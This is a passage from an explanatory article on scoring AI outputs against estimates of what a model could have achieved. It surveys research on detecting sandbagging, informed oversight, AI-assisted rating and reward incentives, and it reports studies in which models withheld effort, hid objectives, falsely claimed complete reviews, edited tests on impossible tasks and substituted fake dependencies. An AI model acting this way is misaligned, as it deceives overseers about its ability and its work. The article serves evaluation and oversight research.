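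A prediction can easily be wrong in either direction, unlike the best score a model has actually reached. It fails when the new task requires a different skill from the tasks used to fit it, or when the model also held back on those tasks. Gan and colleagues studied a setting that lowers a model's score to a chosen level. On reasoning questions the score came within 1.9 points of the target, but when they applied a general calibration to two other benchmarks, the average error was 14.2 points. This is only indirect evidence that calibrations transfer poorly, because they were predicting the effect of a setting rather than a model's natural ability.

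An evaluator can also compare the model with similar ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests checking whether a model falls below the trend set by earlier models, or fails easy problems while solving hard ones. But many abilities don't follow a smooth trend, and a scaffold can make a small model outperform a larger one. The result also depends on which reference models the evaluator chooses, as with the centred scores in *Poolwise*.

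### Why most estimates are lower bounds

A success shows that a model has an ability, barring lucky guesses, leaked answers and rating errors, but a model can also fail at a task it is able to do. The average, the best of n, the contest and elicitation without further training all rely on outputs that the model produced, so they indicate a lower bound on what it can achieve. Even a long run of failures suggests a low success rate only for the same prompt, resources and willingness to succeed.

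*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states this asymmetry as a theorem. Mahran describes a system by which inputs it can tell apart. A system that can tell two inputs apart may still treat them alike, but one that can't has to. Passing a test therefore shows that the system can detect certain differences, but no behavioural test can show that it detects no others unless the system cooperates. The theorem is about what is possible in principle, and it assumes that a system can compute whatever response it needs. It also treats a fine-tuned model as a new system, so it doesn't rule out bringing out hidden abilities through training.

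An upper bound needs an argument about why the model isn't holding anything back. Redwood Research describes two routes. A developer can argue that deliberate underperformance is unlikely in this model, or that training would have removed it. The second route depends on three claims:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalizes underperformance. This requires raters who can recognize better work, or demonstrations as good as the model's best.
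3. Training actually removes the behaviour that it penalizes.

Any of these claims could be wrong. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains the model on five, the model may be holding back on only one of the five it wasn't trained on. Human demonstrations may teach a strategy that doesn't suit the model. On one research-engineering test, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to work like a human might do worse. Developers can test the third claim on password-locked models, whose hidden ability they already know, but a model that holds back without such a lock might respond differently to training.

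Even a sound upper bound applies only to the tools available at the time. A better scaffold may raise the model's performance later, so developers need to leave a safety margin and repeat the test.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, from December 2025, tested whether auditors could tell which models were sandbagging, or withholding effort. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three benign ones. Another team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team made them. In the first phase, the auditors read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, they could also train the models.

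| Phase | Sandbagging models caught | Benign models wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training (160 person-hours) | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training (80 more) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Random guessing would classify 2.5 of the five models correctly on average. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to establish general error rates, but the false alarms show how badly capability estimates can mislead. The auditors were 95% confident that one benign model was sandbagging. It was a copy of a small model they already trusted, with extra layers that did nothing, and they expected more from it because it looked larger.

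Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in an earlier trial with simpler models, but both it and prompting failed here. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them. Training on one correct demonstration was the most useful method. It caught a model that the auditors had missed and helped clear a benign one. The auditors ran out of time to try it on the other sandbagging model's weak task, where it would have raised the score by about 35 points.

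That gain would have overstated the sandbagging, because the password that unlocked the model's full ability raised its score by only 13 points. A single demonstration also raised some benign models' scores by 10 points. Training is therefore better at removing a shortfall than at showing its cause.

A good demonstration may not be available for every task. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, published in 2026, found that even a weak supervisor could restore performance if developers combined fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning. A summary by MATS, an AI safety research programme, adds that neither method was reliable alone, and that success depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, when models could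 tell the difference, the share of true ability recovered with a very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. An evaluator who sees a model's score rise with training therefore can't be sure that the model will perform as well afterwards.

### Noise injection

An earlier method needed no demonstrations. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random changes to a model's parameters. Such changes normally make a model worse, but in a sandbagging model they may disrupt the underperformance before they damage the underlying ability, which raises the score.

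The researchers tried increasing amounts of noise with five random draws and divided each model's highest score by its score without noise. This ratio was at most 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. A simple classifier using only the ratio was 96.2% accurate on models it had not seen in training. Mistral Large underperformed after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment, although nobody had told it to do badly. With noise, its score on 30 grade-school mathematics problems rose from 66.6% to 100%.

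*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* later retested the idea on its two sandbagging models and found much weaker results. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well, and the difference was inconsistent from task to task. Some increase is likely even in an honest model, because the method keeps the highest of many noisy scores. Tice and colleagues had seen large gains in password-locked models too, so the method's success seems to depend on how the underperformance arose. A large jump is still useful evidence of hidden ability, but the absence of one is not good evidence against it.

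### Choosing an estimate for the easy and hard tasks

Suppose the easy task in the opening example is to write a short program, scored by the share of tests it passes, and the hard task is to write a research proposal, which an expert has to read and rate. The program scored 0.80 and the proposal scored 0.40. The table shows hypothetical estimates of what the model could have achieved on each task, with the resulting capability-relative scores in brackets.

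| Estimate | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 32 samples | 0.70 (+0.10) | 0.34 (+0.06) |
| Highest score among the 32 | 0.95 (−0.15) | 0.52 (−0.12) |
| Second, independent score for that output | 0.95 (−0.15) | 0.39 (+0.01) |
| Average after elicitation | 0.93 (−0.13) | 0.42 (−0.02) |

For the program, 0.95 is the best estimate of what the system could have achieved. The test suite can identify the best of the 32 samples and gives it the same score every time, so the system could have returned that program. Elicitation takes more work and gives a slightly lower figure.

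The proposal's top score of 0.52 was mostly a rating error, since a second expert gave the same output only 0.39. The evaluator then gives the model more time and examples of good proposals, and has experts rate new outputs. The average of 0.42 is a better choice because the model reaches it in an ordinary attempt, without anyone picking the best sample.

Both figures are lower bounds, so the shortfalls are at least 0.15 and 0.02, apart from any remaining rating error. The small shortfall on the hard task could mean the model is close to its limit or that elicitation didn't go far enough. If the model's results on related tasks suggested it could reach 0.60, the evaluator should try more elicitation before settling on 0.42, but shouldn't use 0.60 as the estimate until the model has produced work of that quality.

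## What capability-relative scoring asks of raters

A rater giving an absolute score judges only how good the output is, while a capability-relative score also requires judging what better output the system could have produced. Anyone who wants to act on a shortfall must also judge what caused it. If the system couldn't have done better, there was no shortfall and the capability estimate was too high.

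These judgements require different knowledge. A teacher can mark an essay without having met the pupil. To say that the pupil could have done better, she has to know his other work, and to say that he didn't try, she has to know something about the evening he wrote it.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a rater's absolute scores are typically off by 0.1 and the capability estimates by 0.2. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is

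√(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22

This error is more than twice that of the absolute score alone. The easy task in the opening example had a true shortfall of 0.15. With normally distributed errors of this size, the rater would see no shortfall there about 25% of the time, and would see a shortfall of 0.15 or more in about 25% of outputs that have none.

Errors that affect both numbers cancel. A rater who is harsh on one prompt might take 0.10 off everything, scoring the easy-task output at 0.70 and the best attainable output at 0.85. Both numbers are wrong, but the difference is still −0.15. In general, if σ_U and σ_b are the typical errors in the absolute score and the capability estimate, and ρ is the correlation between them, the error in the difference is

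√(σ_U² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_Uσ_b)

If both errors are 0.1 and their correlation is 0.8, the error in the capability-relative score is 0.06, so it is more accurate than the absolute score. If the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, even a perfect correlation only reduces the error in the capability-relative score to 0.1.

A rater's harshness cancels only if the same rater judges both quality levels on the same scale. If a harsh rater scores the output at 0.70 and the estimate of 0.95 comes from someone else, the shortfall looks like 0.25. The error from overlooking a flaw in the submitted output also doesn't cancel, unless the better output has the same flaw. Averaging four independent raters would halve the error of 0.22, but it wouldn't remove any error caused by a mistaken belief that all four share about what the system can do.

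When a model trains on fresh samples, an error in the capability estimate only changes the noise, as long as the rater commits to the estimate before seeing the output. Errors in the absolute score change what the model learns, and some are hard to avoid even for a very capable rater.

### When the model knows something the rater doesn't

The informed oversight problem arises because a system can have information about its output that even a more intelligent rater lacks. For example, a system that plagiarizes an essay only has to find one to copy, but a rater checking for plagiarism would have to compare the essay with everything the system could have copied.

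Arbital gives an example with a partly completed Sudoku. The system has to fill in some of the cells so that they fit at least one full solution. It solves the whole puzzle and submits part of its answer. The rater can solve the puzzle too, but most of the rater's solutions will differ from the system's, so a mismatch proves nothing. (This assumes a very large puzzle with many solutions. A computer could check an ordinary one in a moment.)

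Knowing a system's limit doesn't make up for being unable to judge its work. The clearest example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The system has to output a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. It picks such an input, applies the function and submits the result, which looks random. The rater can estimate the system's capability exactly, because any system that can run the function can get full marks. But the rater still can't tell whether this output deserves 1 or 0, because if the rest of the input has 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities to try.

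In both the Sudoku and the one-way function examples, the system can prove the quality of its output by revealing the full solution or the input. A comment on the Arbital entry contrasts these with tasks where no short proof of quality exists. If the task is to draw a cat picture that contains no hidden message, a rater can be shown that a picture is bad by decoding its message, but there is no comparable way to prove that a picture is good. Writing an original essay seems to be a similar task, since producing the source proves copying, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of originality.

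As a remedy, the entry suggests showing the rater the system's thought process as well as its output. The rater would then have all the information the system used, but would also have to understand how the system represents it.

### Why paying for explanations can fail

Another idea is to reward the system for telling the rater what it knows. In the simplest version, one reward covers both the output's rating and the information in the explanation. William Saunders explains in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when a good explanation would lower the rating, the system can do better by withholding it, or by choosing actions that are easy to explain instead of good ones.

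Suppose an original essay would score 0.7. A copied one would score 0.9 if the rater doesn't find out it was copied and 0.1 if the system admits it. The admission also earns a reward for useful information.

| The system's choice | Total reward, payment of 0.3 | Total reward, payment of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an original essay | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Copy and say nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copy and admit it | 0.4 | 1.1 |

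With the small reward for admitting to copying, the system copies and doesn't admit it, and with the large one, it copies so that it can collect the reward for admitting it. Writing an original essay is never the best choice, whatever the reward, because copying without admitting it always scores 0.9.

Saunders proposes that the rater score each output before reading its explanation, but using everything learned from earlier explanations. The system then earns a reward for an explanation only if the rater learns something new from it. The first time the system copies an essay and admits it, it earns 0.9 plus the explanation reward. After that, the rater knows where to look for copying, so a copied essay earns 0.1, the same admission earns nothing, and writing an original essay becomes the best choice.

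The proposal depends on explanations that help the rater recognize a whole class of bad outputs, and Saunders acknowledges that some deceptive actions may have no such explanation. Training is also harder, because the system is rewarded only once for each type of explanation. There may also be a period when the system can already deceive the rater but can't yet explain how.

For bad outputs that the rater can detect only occasionally, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, so that any action the system knows is forbidden has a negative expected reward. If the rater catches 1% of copied essays, the penalty has to be more than 89 to outweigh a reward of 0.9 the other 99% of the time. But if the same check wrongly accuses 1% of original essays, writing one has a negative expected reward too. The penalty is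 also so rare that a model might train for a long time without receiving it.

### Critiques written by models

Model-written critiques can also help raters find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticize summaries that cover one aspect of a longer text. Human raters who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

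Some of the extra flaws were trivial, and the raters agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful. The researchers also warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may be indistinguishable from a fair critique of a bad one.

A model may detect more flaws than it reports. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues drew two answers from a model and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that its critiques leave out.

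The first method picked better answers on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse ones on addition and reading-comprehension questions. A person checks the critiques, which gives them an advantage in this comparison and may hide some unreported knowledge. On summaries, the gap was about the same for larger models as for smaller ones. Part of that gap may not be concealed knowledge of specific flaws, because a model might recognize the style of a writer who often makes mistakes without detecting what is wrong with a particular summary.

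Whose work the model thinks it is reviewing matters as well. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then checked whether the model reached the right answer anyway. The "blind spot" is

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own / success rate when it is the user's)

A model that corrects 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% over 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length. Tsui found a blind spot of 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average blind spot by 89.3%, so they evidently could correct many of these errors.

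A rater can therefore present the output to the model as someone else's work, in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this, although it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. The benefit may be modest for real mistakes. When Tsui showed models errors that they had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to catch the rest, or they may still have failed to use what they knew.

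A critique is most useful when someone can test it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weaker model to criticize a stronger one's answers and keeps a critique only if the stronger model reaches a correct answer after reading it and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. When a rater tests critiques this way, a successful revision also gives the rater an example of the better work the system can produce with that much help.

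Raters should also say what the flaw is. A rater who rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason is right by luck and may not be next time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on overseeing AI checks only the verdict. They assembled five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts had either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified its errors. An organisation can mix such examples into its raters' work to check whether the raters, or their AI assistants, are finding the real problems.

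### AI raters and splitting the cases

An AI model can also do the rating itself, or share the work with people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict became its rating, and the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict became its confidence.

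The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping raters with the harder sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved average accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was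 wrong. Showing an argument for each side made no significant difference either way.

In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, splitting the cases and giving people the quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of individual unassisted raters had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the harder sentences.

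Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of questions, with GPT-5-mini as the AI rater. The human figures below are majority votes.

| Experiment | AI alone | People alone | Cases split | Split, with help for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: checking facts | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
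| Xu and colleagues: knowledge, long texts, facts and deception | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

The gain from splitting cases between people and the AI is the share that goes to people, multiplied by how much more accurate people are on those cases. In the first experiment, people got 15% of the sentences and were about 11 percentage points more accurate on them, for a gain of 1.6 points. In the second, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence didn't identify those questions well. The gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance, since the study was much too small to detect an effect of that size.

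Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the gain was significant only on questions the AI had answered correctly. The other method broke each question into parts and asked people about the parts where the AI was least sure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on factual searches, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions.

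Breaking up the question didn't help on the three sets of questions about deception. The AI divided a suspicious conversation by subject, so people might get questions about the gardening advice in it but none about whether the AI giving that advice was behaving suspiciously. The AI's confidence on these questions was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Judging whether a system withheld effort is a similar question, so these methods probably won't help a rater much with it. The raters in both experiments were members of the public, and experts might do better.

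Adding more AI raters is easy, but they tend to make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more alike than human ones. If four independent raters each have a typical error of 0.1, their average has a typical error of 0.05. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 0.09, hardly better than one rater. The same paper warns that training pressure concentrates a system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A rater who judged the system's outputs accurately before training may therefore judge them less accurately afterward.

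### Access to the work behind the output

A rater who sees only a final report has to rely on the system's own account of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code for a payments service. The files were small enough for every model to read them all. The researchers checked the record of each run to see what the model had read.

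In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the model left at least one file completely unread. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had read at least part of every file.

A rater with access to the record can establish this shortfall unusually easily. The model could plainly have opened one more file, so the rater doesn't need to estimate the best review it could have written. The record doesn't show why the model skipped the file, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no claim about intent.

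Raters also need to know what to look for in the record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that AI programming agents had written for real users and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work. In a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted when challenged, the most common problem was overstated success. For example, one agent said it had fixed a database error, but its new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

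The researchers then built an automatic detector that compares each claim in a report with the work record, guided by a list of common problems. It scored 93.06% on a measure that accounts for both missed problems and false alarms. The same AI model, given the same records and a simple request to find unfaithful claims, scored about 13 points lower. But the researchers couldn't classify 56 of the 395 retracted claims, because the records didn't establish the relevant facts.

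Work records show what a model did, but the cause of a shortfall may lie in its reasoning. Reading that reasoning can help, though Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that models' written explanations can leave out what drove the answer. Raters can also ask the model. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and found that they became more likely to confess hidden objectives under questioning, even when their instructions pressed them to conceal those objectives. A detailed confession gives the rater something to check, but a denial is much weaker evidence because a model that withheld effort might also fail to admit it.

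### A rating form

The form below keeps the judgements separate. A rater who needs only an absolute score can skip the first question and the last two.

| Question, in order | How to answer | Answer "cannot tell" when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What quality could this system have reached on this task? | Before opening the output, record an estimate, the method behind it and its likely error. | Nobody has tested the system on this task or a close equivalent. |
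| 2. Can I check the qualities that matter? | List what has to be true for the output to be good, and how to check each point. | A serious flaw could be present and no available check would reveal it. |
| 3. How good is the output? | Score it before reading the system's explanation or any critique. | Question 2 left an essential point unchecked. |
| 4. Does further evidence change the score? | Read the explanation, critiques, sources and work record. Record a second score and the specific evidence that changed it. | An unconfirmed claim would change the score substantially. |
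| 5. Is there a real shortfall? | Subtract the estimate from the second score and compare the gap with the combined error. | The gap is less than about twice the combined error. |
| 6. What caused it? | Name the evidence for one cause and against the others. | Two or more causes fit the evidence. |

Raters make the estimate first because seeing a good answer may lead them to raise the standard, which can make training favour worse answers. If they find a better version of the output while answering question 4, they can use it to correct the estimate when investigating a shortfall, but not when setting a training reward. They give the first score before seeing the explanation so that a persuasive explanation can't influence that score unnoticed.

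Raters must be allowed to answer "cannot tell." Jain and colleagues offered their raters a similar option but asked them to avoid it and counted it as an error, which makes sense when measuring accuracy. In ordinary use, the same rule would encourage guessing. Recording "cannot tell" as a middling score is no better, because a system in training could then score higher with an output nobody can check than with a checkable but mediocre one. A score of zero avoids this but penalizes good work that is hard to explain. It is safer to leave such outputs out of training until someone finds a way to check them, and to count them.

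For the short program in the previous section, the rater can clearly answer question 5 but not question 6. The test suite's scores don't vary, so the shortfall is real, and the large gain from elicitation rules out bad luck as the whole explanation. But a poor original prompt or withheld effort could each explain the shortfall, so the rater should answer "cannot tell" until a further test separates them. For the research proposal, the gap was much smaller than the disagreement between the two experts, so the rater can't tell whether there was a shortfall and has no reason to ask about its cause.

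## Tasks beyond reach and targets that move

A score can reward the wrong behaviour even when raters do their job reasonably well. With absolute scores, the risk is greatest on tasks the model can't do, where a convincing fake may be the only output that gets any credit. Capability-relative scores create the risk when good work raises the standard for later work, because the model may then score better overall by holding back. Developers should check for both problems before adopting either kind of score.

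### Why bluffing pays on an impossible task

Suppose a model has to repair a program, and the repair is beyond its ability. An honest attempt and an honest report of failure both score 0. The model can instead write something that looks like a repair and claim that it works. If the rater accepts 5% of such bluffs, bluffing has an expected score of 0.05, and no other option has an expected score above 0.

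Training then amplifies any bluff the rater misses. If the rater accepts one bluff in a group of outputs and gives the rest 0, GRPO reinforces that bluff as strongly as it would a rare real success.

Subtracting a capability estimate from the score doesn't help, because the correct estimate for this task is 0. An honest failure then shows no shortfall, but the bluff still scores higher. The estimate can still show which outputs to recheck, since a score far above a well-founded estimate may mean the model fooled the rater.

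### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about factual questions. If a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under this grading, even a random date is a better answer than "I don't know", because it is right about once in 365 tries.

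Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may score it lower than a fair answer that contains false statements. They prove that guessing maximizes the score when "I don't know" earns no credit, but they don't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from this kind of grading. They trace some false answers to an earlier stage of training, when models learn to imitate large collections of text.

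Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects −1.0 from answering and should abstain, while one that is 95% sure expects +0.5 and should answer.

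### When an unchecked claim pays better than an attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when training teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. If it answers "correct", tests can't confirm the answer, because they can't rule out every bug. The model therefore gets a fixed reward b for answering "correct", without any check, and a reward r for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail.

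On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only when the model finds a working example, which happens with probability p. Honest attempts pay better on average when

p · r / b > 1

One of their coding models had a success rate p of 0.735 before this training, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. On a task the model can't do, p is zero, so no value of r is large enough.

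Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on programs, logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics. They didn't divide rewards by each group's spread, a step that would move the threshold. No run that started above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing, while runs that started well below it usually lost almost all their honest answers. For runs that started just below it, the outcome depended on whether bluffing increased faster than the model improved at honest work. In four runs on logic puzzles that started at 0.95, honest answers fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86.

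The recovery depended on the checker. In four comparison runs, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Valid and invalid attempts then earned the same reward on average, so training did not improve the attempts, and all four runs ended in bluffing.

Runs just above the threshold can look like failures at first. When the coding models started at a ratio of 1.25, their honest answers on buggy programs fell almost to zero before rising. "Correct" is the right answer for programs without bugs, and training on those programs initially pushed the models towards giving that answer for every program. Rewarding "buggy" too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two coding models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%.

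Some models ended up bluffing on the easier logic puzzles, but a simple classifier could still separate true cases from false ones by reading their internal activity. Training had changed what these models reported, while the information about what was true remained. All the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from single runs. The formula is a reasonable starting point for setting a reward, but developers should measure p on their own model and leave a margin.

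### What models do when no honest solution exists

ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al., 2025) is a set of programming tasks with tests altered so that no legitimate solution can pass. Any pass is therefore evidence of cheating. According to *Truthgate* (2026), leading models often passed anyway by editing the tests, changing how the program compares values, or writing special code for the tested inputs. *SpecGuard* (2026) adds that agents commonly did this instead of reporting that the task was inconsistent.

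These results show how trained models behave, but not which part of their training caused that behavior. They suggest that the option to bluff is a practical concern. Forbidding bluffing helps only partly. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up software whose required components were sometimes missing. Telling them not to substitute fake components made them do it less but didn't stop it, and some agents broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small.

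A fair test should also let the agent report a problem instead of cheating. Otherwise the agent may take "make the tests pass" to be the whole job, and cheating is weaker evidence about its honesty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) instructed every agent to write ABORT and explain why if it couldn't complete the task as specified. In one condition, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also told agents that the written specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable.

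### Credit for admitting failure

Allowing a model to admit failure has little effect on training if the admission still scores 0. A developer can give the admission some credit instead. The table shows what a model would do to maximize its expected score if the rater accepts 5% of bluffs and a real success earns 1.

| Credit for admitting failure | Impossible task | Task the model solves 20% of the time | Task it solves 90% of the time |
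|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bluff | Try | Try |
| 0.1 | Admit failure | Try | Try |
| 0.3 | Admit failure | Claim failure without trying | Try |

The credit has to be higher than the rate at which the rater accepts bluffs, and lower than the success rate on any task the model should keep attempting. If the rater accepts 30% of bluffs, no amount of credit works for all three tasks, and the developer has to improve the checking first.

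If a model gets too much credit for reporting failure, it can exploit this by claiming failure on tasks it could have done. It then loses its occasional successes on those tasks, which leaves training with no successes to reinforce, so a task it now solves 20% of the time will probably never become one it solves 80% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw this on grade-school math problems. Their model could initially solve about 70% of them. They gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but ended up attempting at most 3% of the problems when it was about 9.

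The formula from Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 9 for a confidence threshold of 90%. This works if the model can identify which of its answers are reliable. Without that ability, a model that is right 70% of the time would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 by answering everything, so it would score higher by answering nothing. A developer may therefore need to start with a mild penalty and raise it only once the model has learned to identify its reliable answers.

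Another safeguard is to give credit for declining a task only when the task is impossible. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Song and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning had made models less willing to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals. In programming, *SpecGuard* uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to certify that no solution can satisfy both a task's description and its tests. It does this before any agent attempts the task, so the certificate doesn't depend on what the agent claims.

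Neither method covers a task that is possible but beyond this particular model. The developer then needs an estimate of the model's capability to decide whether it deserves credit for admitting it can't do the task. If that estimate comes from the model's own past results, each false admission lowers the estimate and makes the next false admission more believable.

### When good work raises the next target

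Economists have studied the same problem in factories. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise must therefore weigh the reward for better results now against harder targets later. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* recounts that a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its target was given a higher one in later years, so its manager had a reason not to do too well. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

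Suppose a worker can make 10 units a day and has to meet each day's target to keep the job. The worker earns 1 for every unit above the target, and making each unit takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1. The first day's target is 6, and the second day's target equals the first day's output.

| Plan | Day one | Day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort on both days | 10 units against a target of 6: 4 − 1.0 = 3.0 | 10 units against a target of 10: 0 − 1.0 = −1.0 | 2.0 |
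| Hold back on day one | 6 units against a target of 6: 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 10 units against a target of 6: 4 − 1.0 = 3.0 | 2.4 |

Each extra unit on day one earns 1 but raises the next target by 1, which subtracts 1 on day two. The gain and loss cancel, so making four fewer units just saves 0.4 in effort.

A target that moves more slowly helps only when the worker has few days left or cares much less about later pay. If the target moved only halfway towards the latest output, full effort on both days would earn 4.0, and holding back would still earn 2.4. But over a longer period, if the worker's other output stayed the same, an extra unit on day one would raise the next four days' targets by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. That adds up to about 0.94, more than the 0.9 that the unit earned after effort.

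The ratchet effect also requires that the worker knows something the employer doesn't, because an employer who already knew the worker's limit would learn nothing from a good day's output. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, start from the fact that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce.

### Experiments with people

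Workers have long described this behaviour. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a tyre-factory employee from a 1931 study. After workers in one department pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, the company cut the rate, and from then on they were careful not to earn more than $7.

Charness and colleagues recreated the situation in a laboratory, where students played the firms and the able workers. High output in the first stage revealed a worker's ability and let the firm charge a higher fee in the second. A worker who revealed their ability and was charged the higher fee would earn 69 points in total, while one who successfully hid it would earn 92.5. Able workers chose low output 61% of the time, compared with about 4% when there was only one stage. When workers could move between two firms, they never held back. When firms could choose between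 two workers, able workers chose high output 88% of the time.

In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) had participants do real work, filling envelopes for two ten-minute periods, and paid them 20 cents per envelope. In one version, anyone who filled more than 29 in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second.

| What could reduce the second period's pay | Average output in the first period | Share who completed 29 or fewer |
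|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6 | 24% |
| The worker's own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| The output of a group of seven | 33.5 | 29% |
| The same, with time to talk first | 31.7 | 53% |

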